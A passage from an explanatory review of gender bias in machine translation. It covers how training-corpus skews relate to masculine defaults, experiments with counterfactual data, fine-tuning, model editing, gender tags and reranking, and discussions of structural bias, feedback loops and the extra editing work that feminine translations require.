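Pythia and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, and OPT was trained partly on it, yet they had opposite preferences in the short sentences. All five preferred "he" in the WinoBias sentences, which mention occupations. Among Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the Pile, the proportion of fair results ranged from 12% to 31%, with no consistent trend by size.

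Researchers therefore can't predict everything a model does from counts of single words, even when they know the corpus. The difference may come partly from longer word patterns in the text and partly from the training process. Belem and colleagues looked for hidden patterns in their sentences that might explain the preferences, but found none.

### The missing direct test

None of these studies tests the whole argument, from pronoun counts in parallel text to the gender in a translation. The table shows what each one counted.

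| Study | Type of model | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Eluz and colleagues | Text translation | Masculine and feminine job titles in a sample of the training collection |
| Conti and colleagues | Speech translation | Masculine and feminine forms of words for the speaker in the whole training corpus |
| Thaler and colleagues | General language model | Occupations and gendered words in the same sentence, in a sample of the main training corpus |
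| Gadhia and colleagues | General language model | Gendered words, and the gender of people in each occupation, in fine-tuning data |
| Belem and colleagues | General language models | Words near "he" and "she" in the Pile |
| Attanasio and colleagues | General language models, translating | No corpus counts |
| Costa-jussà and colleagues | Text translation | No corpus counts |

The translation studies counted gendered forms of the same word, while the studies that counted nouns near pronouns or other gendered words examined English text generation. Combining their results means assuming that a general language model and a translation system learn in similar ways, and that an imbalance between gendered forms in German has the same kind of effect as an association between nouns and pronouns in English.

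A limited search found no study that measures how often nouns occur with "he" and "she" in parallel text and compares these counts with a translation system's choices for the same nouns. Wisniewski and colleagues' comparison of a French–English system with a language model trained on the English half of its data comes closest. But they reported averages for groups of nouns, so their results don't show whether nouns with a stronger association had more skewed translations.

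Researchers could test this directly with public Finnish–English text. They would count how often "he" and "she" occur with each English noun, train a system on the text and have it translate new Finnish sentences about the same nouns, using the gender-neutral pronoun "hän". If the argument is right, nouns that occur with a higher share of "he" in the training text should also get a higher probability of "he" in translation, measured before decoding exaggerates the differences. To show that the counts are a cause, they would then have to swap the pronouns for some nouns in the training text, leave the others unchanged and train the system again.

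## What happens when the association is changed or overridden

Nobody appears to have swapped the gender of pronouns associated with only some nouns and then trained a translation system from scratch. Researchers have made cruder changes to the training text, edited finished models, given systems the gender of the people in a sentence, or changed how systems choose among candidate translations. They mostly wanted to reduce bias, but their results also help show where it comes from. If changing the text reduces the bias, the text probably caused some of it. When changing only the final choice is enough to reduce it, the system could already produce the right form.

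### Balancing pronouns and balancing nouns

The obvious way to correct a corpus with too much "he" is to add sentences with "she" until the two are equally common. In the invented corpus, where "he" is twice as common as "she", a developer could include every "she" sentence twice. Counterfactual augmentation, which takes more work, adds a copy of every gendered sentence with the gender reversed, so "the nurse finished her shift" also appears as "the nurse finished his shift". The table shows the share of "she" under each method.

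| | Original | "She" sentences doubled | Swapped copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 67% | 80% | 50% |
| engineer | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| cashier | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| whole corpus | 33% | 50% | 50% |

Doubling the "she" counts reduces the volume skew from 1 bit to 0. The noun-specific skews stay at −2 bits for "nurse" and 1.585 bits for "engineer", because each noun's count with "she" grows by the same factor as the corpus total for "she". Of the three nouns, only "cashier" crosses the 50% mark. Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped removes both kinds of skew, because each noun then occurs equally often with each pronoun.

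On WinoMT, overall balancing should therefore reduce ΔG, the performance gap between men and women, more than ΔS, the performance gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. These gaps only loosely measure the effect of balancing, because WinoMT sentences contain a gender cue and a system can also improve by using the cue better.

### Swapping genders in parallel text

Swapping gendered words is fairly easy in English, where only a few words change, but in parallel text the translation has to change too, including its articles and adjectives. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, simplified this by swapping words such as "he" and "she" in the English sentences and having their existing system translate the result. They then fine-tuned that system on the original and swapped sentences together.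 Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 64.0% in German and from 49.6% to 52.8% in Spanish, but fell from 51.3% to 48.3% in Hebrew, while BLEU hardly changed.

The shortcut's weakness is that a biased system generated the new translations. Saunders and Byrne tested the effect of this by fine-tuning on unswapped English sentences, once with the human translations and once with the system's own. ΔG was higher with the system's translations in all three languages (20.0 against 15.9 in German, 23.0 against 12.2 in Hebrew).

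In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023), Microsoft researchers Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary changed the translations directly. They picked short sentences with one job title and one gendered pronoun from their system's training text, at most ten per job. They switched the gender of the English pronoun, and software changed the job title in the translation and the words that agree with it. For example, "Le soldat allemand est très content" (the German soldier is very happy) became "La soldate allemande est très contente". The fine-tuning data came to 413 sentence pairs for Spanish and just over 1,000 each for French and Italian, compared with 35 to 135 million in the original training data.

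| Target language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ΔG before | ΔG after | ΔS before | ΔS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 55.8% | 77.2% | 18.3 | −4.4 | 17.9 | 16.9 |
| French | 53.5% | 70.6% | 10.3 | −7.6 | 30.8 | 22.0 |
| Italian | 41.2% | 57.3% | 32.2 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 8.2 |

BLEU fell by at most 0.3 points on any test set. In Spanish, the lean towards men disappeared while the stereotype gap (ΔS) stayed almost the same, as you would expect from removing volume skew alone, even though the new sentences were balanced job by job. Perhaps a few sentences per job can weaken a general preference for masculine forms but can't undo what the system learned about each job from millions of sentences. The two effects are harder to separate in French and Italian, where ΔS fell by almost nine points.

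Some errors in the translations also do not affect the scores. For "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car", the original French system made both people masculine but correctly translated "she" as "elle". A version fine-tuned on the swapped pairs and some other sentences produced "La coiffeuse a crié à la conductrice parce qu'il a percuté la voiture". This correctly makes the driver a woman, but it also makes the hairdresser a woman, which the English does not specify, and translates "she" as "il" (he). WinoMT counts this translation as correct because it checks only the driver's gender.

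Naik and colleagues traced the wrong pronoun to faulty swaps. In one pair, the English had "she" and the French had "la cliente", but the software had left "il" unchanged. The selected sentences contained about three times as many instances of "he" as "she", so swapping paired "she" with "il" far more often than "he" with "elle". The researchers did not see the opposite error, and neither the original system nor versions fine-tuned without these sentences made the original one. This accident is fairly good evidence for the general mechanism, because a new pairing in about a thousand sentences produced a new systematic error, although the pairing was between an English and a French pronoun rather than a noun and a pronoun.

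Accuracy gains on WinoMT may be misleading, as the example of the feminine hairdresser suggests. In all three languages, the researchers often found that translations gave both people the pronoun's gender. They suspect that fine-tuning may teach a system to copy the gender of any pronoun in the sentence without working out whom it refers to.

### Fine-tuning on 388 sentences

Saunders and Byrne had more success with a tiny set of sentences written for the purpose. They put each of 194 jobs into "The [job] finished his work" and "The [job] finished her work", and checked the translations by hand. Fine-tuning on these 388 sentences took minutes.

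The original system translated "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty" into German with "den Entwickler, weil er", so the wrong gender spread from the noun to the pronoun. A correct translation has "die Entwicklerin, weil sie". The table shows the German results, where ΔS is a difference in accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60.1% | 18.6 | 13.4 | 42.7 |
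| Fine-tuned without WinoMT's jobs | 71.2% | 3.9 | 10.6 | 40.6 |
| Fine-tuned with all 194 jobs | 78.3% | −0.7 | 6.5 | 40.8 |
| All jobs, trained for longer | 85.3% | −3.2 | 6.3 | 36.5 |
| Longer-trained system chooses only the genders | 81.7% | −2.4 | 1.5 | 42.5 |

The second row is the most informative about the mechanism. For this version, the researchers removed every job that occurs in WinoMT and substituted sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work". The new sentences could not directly change how the system associated the tested jobs with gender, yet most of the gap between men and women disappeared. The system must have learned something general, either a weaker masculine default or better use of the pronoun. Including the tested jobs reduced ΔS further, from 10.6 to 6.5 in German and from 28.9 to 20.2 in Hebrew, as expected if part of the bias is tied to individual nouns.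 The Spanish ΔS is hard to interpret because the original system made more than six people masculine for each one it made feminine. Iluz and colleagues fine-tuned only the embedding layer of OPUS-MT, which reduced ΔG in German but increased ΔS.

The drop in BLEU to 36.5 is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it adapts to a narrow set of examples. Saunders and Byrne reduced the forgetting by penalizing changes to parameters that mattered to the original system, and reached 74.2% accuracy with a BLEU score of 42.2. Naik and colleagues recovered most of the lost quality by mixing a random sample of the original training text into the 388 sentences.

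In the last row of the table, the original system writes the translation and the fine-tuned one may change only the gender of the words, for example from "der Arzt" to "die Ärztin". This method needs no access to the original system, so Saunders and Byrne also applied it to the commercial translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected. Accuracy for Google's German translations rose from 59.4% to 80.0%.

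### Adding sentences about women or men

Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*, searched human-written English text for sentences whose gendered words all referred to women, or all to men, and had their own system translate them. They discarded any translation that contained a word of the opposite grammatical gender. One discarded sentence began "Another passenger was held for three days for using her phone", because the German had "er" and "sein" (he and his). The researchers added equal numbers of feminine and masculine sentences to the original parallel text and trained a new system.

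Average accuracy over five target languages rose from 52.4% to 58.8%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen sentences, also translated by the system, raised it only to 52.7%, so the improvement came from how the sentences were selected. BLEU never fell by more than 0.3 points. People who checked samples of the translations confirmed the improvement in German (from 79% to 93% correct) and Italian (from 50% to 65%), but found none in Russian.

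The researchers also trained systems with only the feminine or only the masculine sentences added. They measured ΔR, the percentage of men translated as masculine minus the percentage of women translated as feminine.

| ΔR | German | French | Hebrew | Italian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training text | 18.8 | 13.3 | 30.9 | 50.9 | 46.6 |
| Feminine sentences added | −1.0 | 5.6 | 25.1 | 24.6 | 43.0 |
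| Masculine sentences added | 22.0 | 25.0 | 34.7 | 65.0 | 50.9 |

The gap moved in the expected direction in all ten cases. Extra training on gender cues can't explain this, because both sets of sentences provided it. This is strong evidence that the amount of text about each gender helps cause the masculine default. It doesn't show much about particular nouns, because the researchers did not select sentences by noun.

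ΔR also helps interpret the negative ΔG values in the earlier tables. WinoMT includes 240 sentences with a neutral pronoun, and a system that translates the people in them as masculine lowers its precision for men. ΔG can then fall below zero even if the system handles men and women equally well. Choubey and colleagues' German system with both sets of sentences had a ΔG of −4.4 but a ΔR of −0.3.

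### Editing a language model

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to remove the associations from a trained model, ALMA-R, which is a version of Llama 2 trained further for translation. They prompted it to translate sentences such as "The [job] is there" into German, where the first word has to be "der" or "die", using 219 jobs that people associate with one gender. They then looked for the parts of the model's internal numbers that carried the stereotype, and changed the model's parameters to cancel them. The aim was to make "der" and "die" about equally probable when nothing in the sentence indicates gender.

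In German, ΔS fell from 30.5 to 20.5, but ΔG rose from 3.7 to 10.0. In Czech, ΔS fell from 26.3 to 21.6, but ΔG rose from 2.1 to 17.7. In Naik and colleagues' Spanish result, by contrast, ΔG fell and ΔS hardly changed. A single bias with a single cause would be unlikely to produce both patterns, so the masculine default and the stereotypes seem to be partly separate, as the division into volume skew and noun-specific skew implies.

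ΔG rose partly because stereotypes and real gender overlap inside the model. Limisiewicz and colleagues therefore made a second version that spares the parts most involved in words with a definite gender, such as "king" and "queen". This kept ΔG at 3.3 in German, but it still rose to 14.6 in Czech. The paper lists the German ΔS as 22.6 in one table and 14.4 in another. Even with this protection, an edit to the ordinary Llama 2 model removed 54% to 69% of the signal for real gender along with about 99% of the signal for stereotypes.

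Editing with German prompts alone also reduced ΔS in Czech, to 15.1, and in Russian, from 10.2 to 4.0. A language model may therefore store some of these associations in a form that several languages share, in which case word counts in any one language would not fully predict its output. The editing moderately lowered translation quality as measured by COMET, an automatic score, from 86.7 to about 85 for translations into German and from 89.7 to about 88.5 for translations into Czech.

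Better use of gender cues need not weaken the masculine default, as Manna and colleagues found with TowerPlus.

### Telling the system the gender

Another approach leaves the associations in place and gives the system the missing gender information. English "secretary" can become "sekretārs" (masculine) or "sekretāre" (feminine) in Latvian, and the sentence "The secretary asked for details" doesn't show which is correct. Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations*, trained systems to use a gender tag on each English word. During training, software found the grammatical gender of each word in the translation and copied it to the matching English word. The researchers randomly replaced some tags with "unknown" so the systems would also work without them.

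Each new sentence needs tags before it can be translated. The researchers tried correct tags taken from WinoMT and tags from software that identifies whom a pronoun refers to.

| Target language | Accuracy: ordinary system | Software tags | Correct tags | ΔS: ordinary system | Correct tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.7% | 81.5% | 89.0% | 14.4 | 1.7 |
| French | 48.6% | 74.4% | 81.5% | 11.8 | 2.8 |
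| Russian | 32.3% | 51.4% | 55.9% | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Latvian | 27.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 9.6 | 10.3 |

In German and French, a correct gender tag nearly eliminated the stereotype gap (ΔS). In the prior-and-cue model, the tag is a cue strong enough to outweigh almost any prior. In Russian and Latvian, the tag raised accuracy but did not change ΔS. Part of the reason may be that the ordinary Russian system translated 8.4 people as masculine for each one it translated as feminine, which hid some of its stereotyping. With all tags set to "unknown", BLEU scores stayed within 0.4 points of those of the ordinary systems, and only the drop in Russian was statistically significant.

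Stafanovičs and colleagues describe an earlier method that adds a phrase such as "she said:" before the sentence. It works with an existing system but gives the whole sentence one gender, so it can't handle a sentence with both a female doctor and a male nurse. With a general language model, a user can write in the prompt that the secretary is a woman. There is little evidence on how reliably this works. In the July 2026 example from Manna and colleagues, ChatGPT used a feminine form for a housekeeper even though the sentence called him "he", so stating the gender does not guarantee the right form.

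### Choosing differently among the same candidates

Saunders and colleagues selected from a list of candidate translations, leaving the data and the model unchanged. The list includes versions of the best candidate that differ only in gender. A separate language model identifies whom the English pronoun refers to, and the procedure then ranks candidates that give that person the right gender above the others. If several do, it picks the most probable.

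| Accuracy | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Gender variants added, most probable chosen | 59.0% | 48.3% | 47.3% |
| Gender variants added, chosen by the pronoun | 81.8% | 63.5% | 62.8% |

BLEU barely changed, at 42.6 instead of 42.7 for German. The middle row shows that offering the system both genders did not help. The right translation was often on the list, but the system still gave the wrong gender a higher probability.

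One news sentence mentions "Calderon, who had led polls before election day". In German, "who" becomes "der" or "die" depending on Calderon's gender, and earlier sentences had shown that Calderon was a woman. The system gave the translation with "der" a log probability of −12.3 and the one with "die" −14.6. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the masculine version was about ten times as probable. When Calderon's gender is supplied, the procedure picks "die".

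Reranking also improved a system already debiased with Saunders and Byrne's method, from 79.6% to 83.6% in German and from 62.1% to 73.9% in Spanish. So after balanced fine-tuning, the system still ranked many correct translations below incorrect ones.

### Showing both genders

Reranking can't identify the right gender when the source doesn't state one. Since 2018, Google has addressed this by showing two translations. According to Google's research blog, the feature initially covered single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and Turkish phrases and sentences translated into English.

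As of June 2026, the feature is still partial, according to Google Translate's help page. Users can get feminine and masculine versions of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer. The versions are listed alphabetically by label, so in English the feminine comes first. The feature doesn't work with every Google Translate option, and Google promises more languages "soon". In 2018, Kuczmarski wrote that Google was also thinking about non-binary gender, but the help page lists only feminine and masculine versions.

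In July 2026, DeepL's *Features* help page listed a way to select alternative translations and a setting for formal or informal tone. The alternatives may include the other gender, but a user who doesn't read German won't notice that "Arzt" is masculine and so has no reason to look for a feminine alternative. ChatGPT gave one Italian translation of each sentence in the July 2026 example.

When a system shows both a feminine and a masculine translation, the association no longer determines which gender the user gets, though it remains in the model. Showing both is practical for a sentence about one person, but hardly for a long document.

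### Leaving the gender open

A neutral translation avoids choosing between masculine and feminine. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can produce one when appropriate. It used sentences from the European Parliament, half of which state a gender. The usual German translation of "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law" has the masculine "die Rentner", while a neutral one has "die Menschen in Rente" (people in retirement). Five open models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, had to label each English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it into Italian, Spanish, German or Greek.

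The models labelled most sentences correctly, but after writing "neutral", many still produced a gendered translation more than half the time. Instructions on how to write neutrally helped, especially with the larger models. An analysis of the best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, found that its own "neutral" label contributed about as much to its wrongly gendered translations as to its neutral ones.

These models usually identified that the gender was unspecified, so failure to detect this can't be the main reason for their masculine translations. The masculine form was probably the more likely wording. Neutral wordings may also be at a disadvantage because there are so many of them. When three professional translators neutralised the same sentence, they all chose the same wording in only 9% to 15% of cases, so no single neutral phrase is likely to appear in the training text as often as the masculine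 noun.

Prompts can have side effects too. In *FairTranslate*'s English–French tests, more detailed instructions improved the inclusive forms produced by three models but worsened those produced by a fourth. Translations of sentences about men and women tended to get worse, and those about men declined more.

Fine-tuning can teach a neutral form more reliably. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) fine-tuned mBART-50, a dedicated translation system, on 5,430 examples from languages without gendered pronouns, including varied copies of some examples. One Finnish test sentence mentions a king and a queen before "Hän on avulias ja ystävällinen", which could describe either. The expected English is "One is helpful and kind". The fine-tuned system was right in 87.6% of test sentences, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4 and 22.8% for Google Translate.

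That comparison favors the fine-tuned system because about 60% of the sentences in the full dataset require a neutral pronoun, for which the researchers chose "one", a word few translators would use. GPT-4 was right in 89.3% of the sentences whose context determines the gender, and these sentences account for nearly all of its score. The experiment does show that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can make a system use a neutral pronoun where it previously used gendered ones, even for Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in the fine-tuning data. However, general translation quality suffered, with COMET scores on ordinary text falling in all six languages, for example from 0.07 to −0.11 for Turkish.

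## In what sense the bias is structural, and who bears its cost

A bias is structural when it results from regularities across many sources and would arise even if nobody wrote a biased rule or intended a biased result. In translation, these regularities are found in language use ("he" is more common than "she"), in records of work (men gave most of the speeches in the European Parliament's proceedings) and in grammar (Spanish requires a gender where English has none). The training objective adds to the bias by rewarding the more frequent form when the source gives no cue to gender.

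Structural bias is bias that would remain if unprejudiced people ran the usual training procedure correctly on the usual text. It differs from random error, software faults and designers' prejudice. Random error has no preferred direction. A system that chose each doctor's gender by coin toss would make many mistakes, but it would misgender men and women equally often. A software fault is a departure from what the developers meant the program to do, and correcting the faulty part removes it. A designer's prejudice would be a choice someone made because they believe that doctors are men.

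The writers of the training text may well be prejudiced, and their sentences contribute to the skew. Accurate sentences also contribute to it, such as a report that a nurse finished her shift.

### Pre-existing, technical and emergent bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three categories in 1996, and Savoldi and colleagues applied them to machine translation in their 2021 survey.

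Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, habits and attitudes outside the system. The European Parliament corpus has few female speakers because fewer women held seats. Words also carry such attitudes. In French, a "couturier" is a fashion designer, but a "couturière" is a seamstress. The survey also cites a corpus search by Romaine that found 155 phrases such as "woman doctor" or "lady doctor" and only 14 instances of "male doctor". These phrases add feminine words to the counts for "doctor" while presenting a female doctor as an exception, so a corpus with equal counts could still portray female and male doctors unequally.

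Technical bias comes from the way developers build, train and test a system, including the beam search and shared encoders discussed in earlier sections. Testing can also hide this bias, because a system that defaults to masculine forms scores well on test sentences that are mostly about men.

Emergent bias appears when people use a system in ways its developers did not plan for, or when expectations change. Google Translate used to translate "professor" into Italian only as the masculine "professore". It added the feminine "professoressa" in 2018, which Savoldi and colleagues treat as a response to changing values. The old translation had not become less accurate, but more users objected to it.

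Savoldi and colleagues place the three categories on a continuum, and a single error can involve all of them. Suppose a company trains a system on parliamentary speeches and a woman uses it to translate her CV. The shortage of female speakers is pre-existing, the choice of speeches as training data is technical, and the mismatch between the speeches and her CV is emergent. Structural bias, as defined above, includes the pre-existing part and whatever follows from standard training methods, but not every choice a developer makes.

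A structural skew is not necessarily unfair. Savoldi and colleagues call a system biased only if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others, so identifying bias requires making a moral judgement as well as measuring the skew.

### Testing the argument

The argument for a structural cause is that the errors run in one direction, recur in systems built by different teams, and are not caused by any single document.

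Gender errors in machine translation do not always favor the masculine, but they are predictable from the noun and the person's gender. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) reports that Google Translate gave masculine forms for 91 of 157 gender-neutral English words and feminine forms for 32. Nurses are often translated as women, and ChatGPT has used a feminine form for a male housekeeper. Manna and colleagues found that dedicated translation systems often failed to use the feminine for women in jobs associated with men but had no comparable difficulty with men in jobs associated with women, a difference that rules out random error.

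There is strong evidence that the bias recurs across systems and languages. Stanovsky and colleagues found biased errors in all six systems they tested, in all eight target languages, and seven years later Murillo and colleagues found a masculine preference in all 15 systems they tested. The bias also appears in languages with much less text online. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation for Amharic, Tigrinya, and Afaan Oromoo* (Sewunetie, Tonja and colleagues, 2024) shows Google Translate turning "The doctor is coming" into a masculine Amharic sentence and "The nurse is coming" into a feminine one. Human evaluators found gender bias in about 93% of the Afaan Oromoo sentences, 80% of the Tigrinya ones and 72% of the Amharic ones.

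But these systems are not fully independent. Many learned from the same web pages and parliamentary proceedings, and some are modified versions of others, as TowerInstruct is of Llama 2. Fifteen systems with the same bias are therefore weaker evidence than fifteen separate experiments. A flaw in one widely used dataset could also produce errors in all of them, and developers could remove that flaw by replacing the dataset. However, the skew appears in corpora as different as news, fiction and Wikipedia, which is better evidence against this explanation than the number of biased systems.

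Savoldi and colleagues add that gender problems occurred in all three generations of translation technology: systems with handwritten rules, statistical systems and neural networks. But the same output can have different causes, since a programmer may have explicitly coded the masculine default into a system with handwritten rules.

For common nouns, arithmetic supports the claim that no single document is responsible for the bias. Deleting one of the 300 sentences that pair "nurse" with "she" in the invented corpus lowers the feminine share from 66.7% to 66.6%. The claim is weaker for rare nouns, since one long article could supply most of the pronouns near "phlebotomist". It is also weaker for text that developers add late in training, since a few hundred sentences can change a system's behaviour considerably.

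Even with these corrections, the three observations don't by themselves show that the bias is structural, because developers everywhere could share a prejudice or make the same careless choice. The training text is a better explanation because, in the experiments described earlier, adding sentences about women or men shifted the gap in the expected direction. These experiments are stronger evidence of a structural cause for the masculine default than for the stereotype attached to each noun, because nobody has shown that corpus counts predict translations noun by noun.

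Structural bias is also broader than biased data. Conti and colleagues conclude that imbalances in the training data cannot fully explain the bias in speech translation. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that blaming the data alone ignores the history and social injustice that shaped it.

### Does a structural cause excuse the developers?

Developers choose the training text, the decoding method and the number of translations that users see. Someone could reasonably object that calling the bias "structural" makes these decisions sound like facts of nature.

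Good evidence supports the objection. Systems differ widely in how well they use gender cues, and Manna and colleagues found that instruction tuning weakened the masculine default. The need for extra computation is also a weaker excuse for showing only one gender than it used to be. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues at Apple, 2024) describes a way to produce all grammatically correct gender alternatives with a standard translation model, without extra components or additional computation when translating. If a company can offer both "enfermera" and "enfermero" for "nurse" with little extra computation, showing only one is a design decision.

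But someone can still be responsible for a bias that has a structural cause. A building company doesn't cause earthquakes, but it is responsible for putting up a weak building in an earthquake zone if it knew about the danger and could have reduced it at a reasonable cost. Savoldi and colleagues take a similar position, writing that by describing pre-existing bias they "are not condoning" its reproduction in translation.

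By this standard, developers are more responsible for some decisions than for others. They have known about the masculine default since at least 2014, when Schiebinger publicized it. They fully control whether a short phrase gets one translation or two, but had very little control over how newspapers wrote about nurses in the 1980s. Some remedies also lower translation quality or produce long lists of alternatives for sentences that mention several people. A bias can therefore have a structural origin and still persist in a particular product partly by choice.

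### Whether translations feed the bias back into training

Many machine translations end up on web pages, and developers collect web pages to train new systems. If the translations are more skewed by gender than human writing, each generation of systems could learn from a more skewed web than the last. *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages* (2024) states that translation errors "could and do become solidified" in systems over time. For this to happen with gender, the web must contain a lot of machine translation, the translations must be more skewed than other text, and training on them must increase the skew.

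There is good evidence that the web contains a large amount of machine-translated text. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) grouped 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages with their translations. Sentences that appeared in eight or more languages were markedly worse translations than those that appeared in two, which suggests that machines had produced them. Such sentences were especially common in languages with little text online. The paper concludes that machine translation makes up most of the translated text in these languages and a large fraction of all their web text. The pages it studied date from 2017 to 2020, and it did not measure gender.

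The evidence that translation makes text more skewed is less direct. *Lost in Translation* (2019) suggested that systems might worsen gender bias by overusing forms that are already dominant, but noted that there was not yet empirical evidence for this. *Machine Translationese* (2021) compared the variety of words and word forms in translations with that in the systems' training data. Savoldi and colleagues' survey cites both as evidence that forms rare in training become rarer in the output, and suggests that feminine forms may be among them. The amplification studies described earlier are consistent with this. However, some general language models overrepresent women in English stories, and training later models on that text could push them towards feminine forms.

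*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports the closest test of repeated training. The researchers trained a small language model on 27,752 English biographies of people in 28 professions, had it write new biographies, trained on those and repeated the process for five rounds. The model either continued the opening of a real biography or wrote a new one after seeing three real examples. In some settings the researchers kept training the same model, and in others they started each round with a fresh copy.

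After each round, the model had to choose the right profession for each real biography from two options, such as nurse and physician. The table shows a single score that combines the differences in accuracy between men and women in the same profession. A higher score means a larger gap.

| Setting | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, continued biographies | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
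| Same model, new biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Fresh copy, continued biographies | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Fresh copy, new biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in the first round in every setting, and in the first setting it moved in the stereotypical direction for nurses and professors. The figures only partly support Proskurina and colleagues' description of this as a self-reinforcing process. With fresh copies and continued biographies, almost the whole increase came in the first round, so the model's own text did not make the bias steadily worse. In the second row, the gap returned nearly to its starting point. By then the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would achieve, so the smaller gap may only reflect a damaged model.

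The experiment also used English biographies rather than translations, and a model far smaller than those in commercial use. Nobody appears to have measured the whole cycle for gender in translation. Feedback does not always increase bias. Choubey and colleagues trained systems partly on an earlier system's translations and reduced bias by balancing the sentences by gender and filtering out faulty translations. The danger comes from unfiltered text, and is probably greatest for languages in which machine translation makes up much of the web.

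### Harm to portrayal and unequal service

Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm concerns how a group is portrayed. It includes under-representation, as when a translation turns most of the women in a text into men, and stereotyping, as when women appear mainly in less prestigious jobs. Allocational harm concerns who gets resources or opportunities. A translation service is itself a resource, so one that works less well for women causes allocational harm.

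The two kinds of harm can occur separately. A woman who corrects every masculine form in her translated biography spends extra time, but her readers see an accurate portrayal. If a website automatically translates an article about her and the translation uses "he", the site's readers are misinformed even if she has never used the service. A single error can also do both. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) gives the example of a mistranslated reference to a female mechanic, which reinforces a stereotype and also means that the system performs worse for women.

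Machine translation can also misrepresent people by changing how their own writing sounds. Savoldi and colleagues' survey describes a study in which Hovy and others translated online reviews with commercial systems, then used software to guess the writers' age and gender. The translations made the writers seem older and more male. Savoldi and colleagues also argue that biased translations can damage people's self-esteem and strengthen prejudice over time. These effects are plausible but harder to measure than the time someone spends correcting a text.

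### The extra work for feminine translations

In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured the work of correcting machine translations. They first reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 had involved people in measuring bias, mostly to judge a system's output. They then recruited 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students to correct Google Translate's Italian, Spanish or German translations of English texts.

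Each test used 250 sentences. One person corrected a translation so that it referred to a woman, and another corrected the same translation so that it referred to a man. Every participant did both kinds of correction, on different sentences, and none knew the purpose of the study. The table shows total editing time in hours and minutes, and the number of edits per 100 words.

| Target language and text | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits, feminine | Edits, masculine |
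|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated in the English | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Italian, speakers referring to themselves | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Italian, gender not stated | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Spanish, gender not stated | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| German, gender not stated | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Italian, gender not stated (students) | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.2 | 1.8 |
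| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.7 | 4.0 |

On average, feminine translations took about twice as long to edit as masculine ones and needed 3.2 times as many edits. The gap was smallest when the English stated the person's gender, but it didn't disappear. The students had the largest relative gap in edits. They changed little except the gendered words, so their figures may best isolate the effect of gender.

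The times probably exaggerate the difference somewhat, because sentences that participants left unchanged counted as taking zero time, even though participants had to read them. On average, they left 186 of the 250 masculine translations unchanged, but only 29 of the feminine ones. Counting reading time as zero doesn't affect the edit counts.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated who would pay for the extra work on the Italian texts. If a translator charges by the amount of editing, a text of 5,629 words would cost €202.63 in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine. The prices differ because the rate rises at 10 edits per 100 words, and the feminine texts averaged 10.9. Slightly less editing would have made the prices equal. If the translator charges a fixed rate per word, the client pays €177.30 either way and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

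Automatic scores predicted this effort poorly. The difference in BLEU between feminine and masculine versions correlated at only −0.19 with the difference in edits, so a developer relying on BLEU could misjudge how much work a system creates for women. The comparison did not include accuracy on WinoMT, which might predict the effort better.

The study used sentences that always required a gendered word, as biographies and CVs often do. Other texts would need fewer corrections for their length. The study also covered only Google Translate, and a general language model's translations might need fewer corrections if the user stated the person's gender in the prompt. Men can be affected too, but far fewer of the masculine translations needed correction.

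### People who use neither "he" nor "she"

Forms that include non-binary people, whose gender is neither male nor female or who have no gender, may be so rare in the training text that a system hardly ever produces them. Inclusive job titles, for example, were almost absent from the German text in OPUS-100. By contrast, a system usually gives the feminine form of a common noun some probability, and a clear cue can make it the most likely form.

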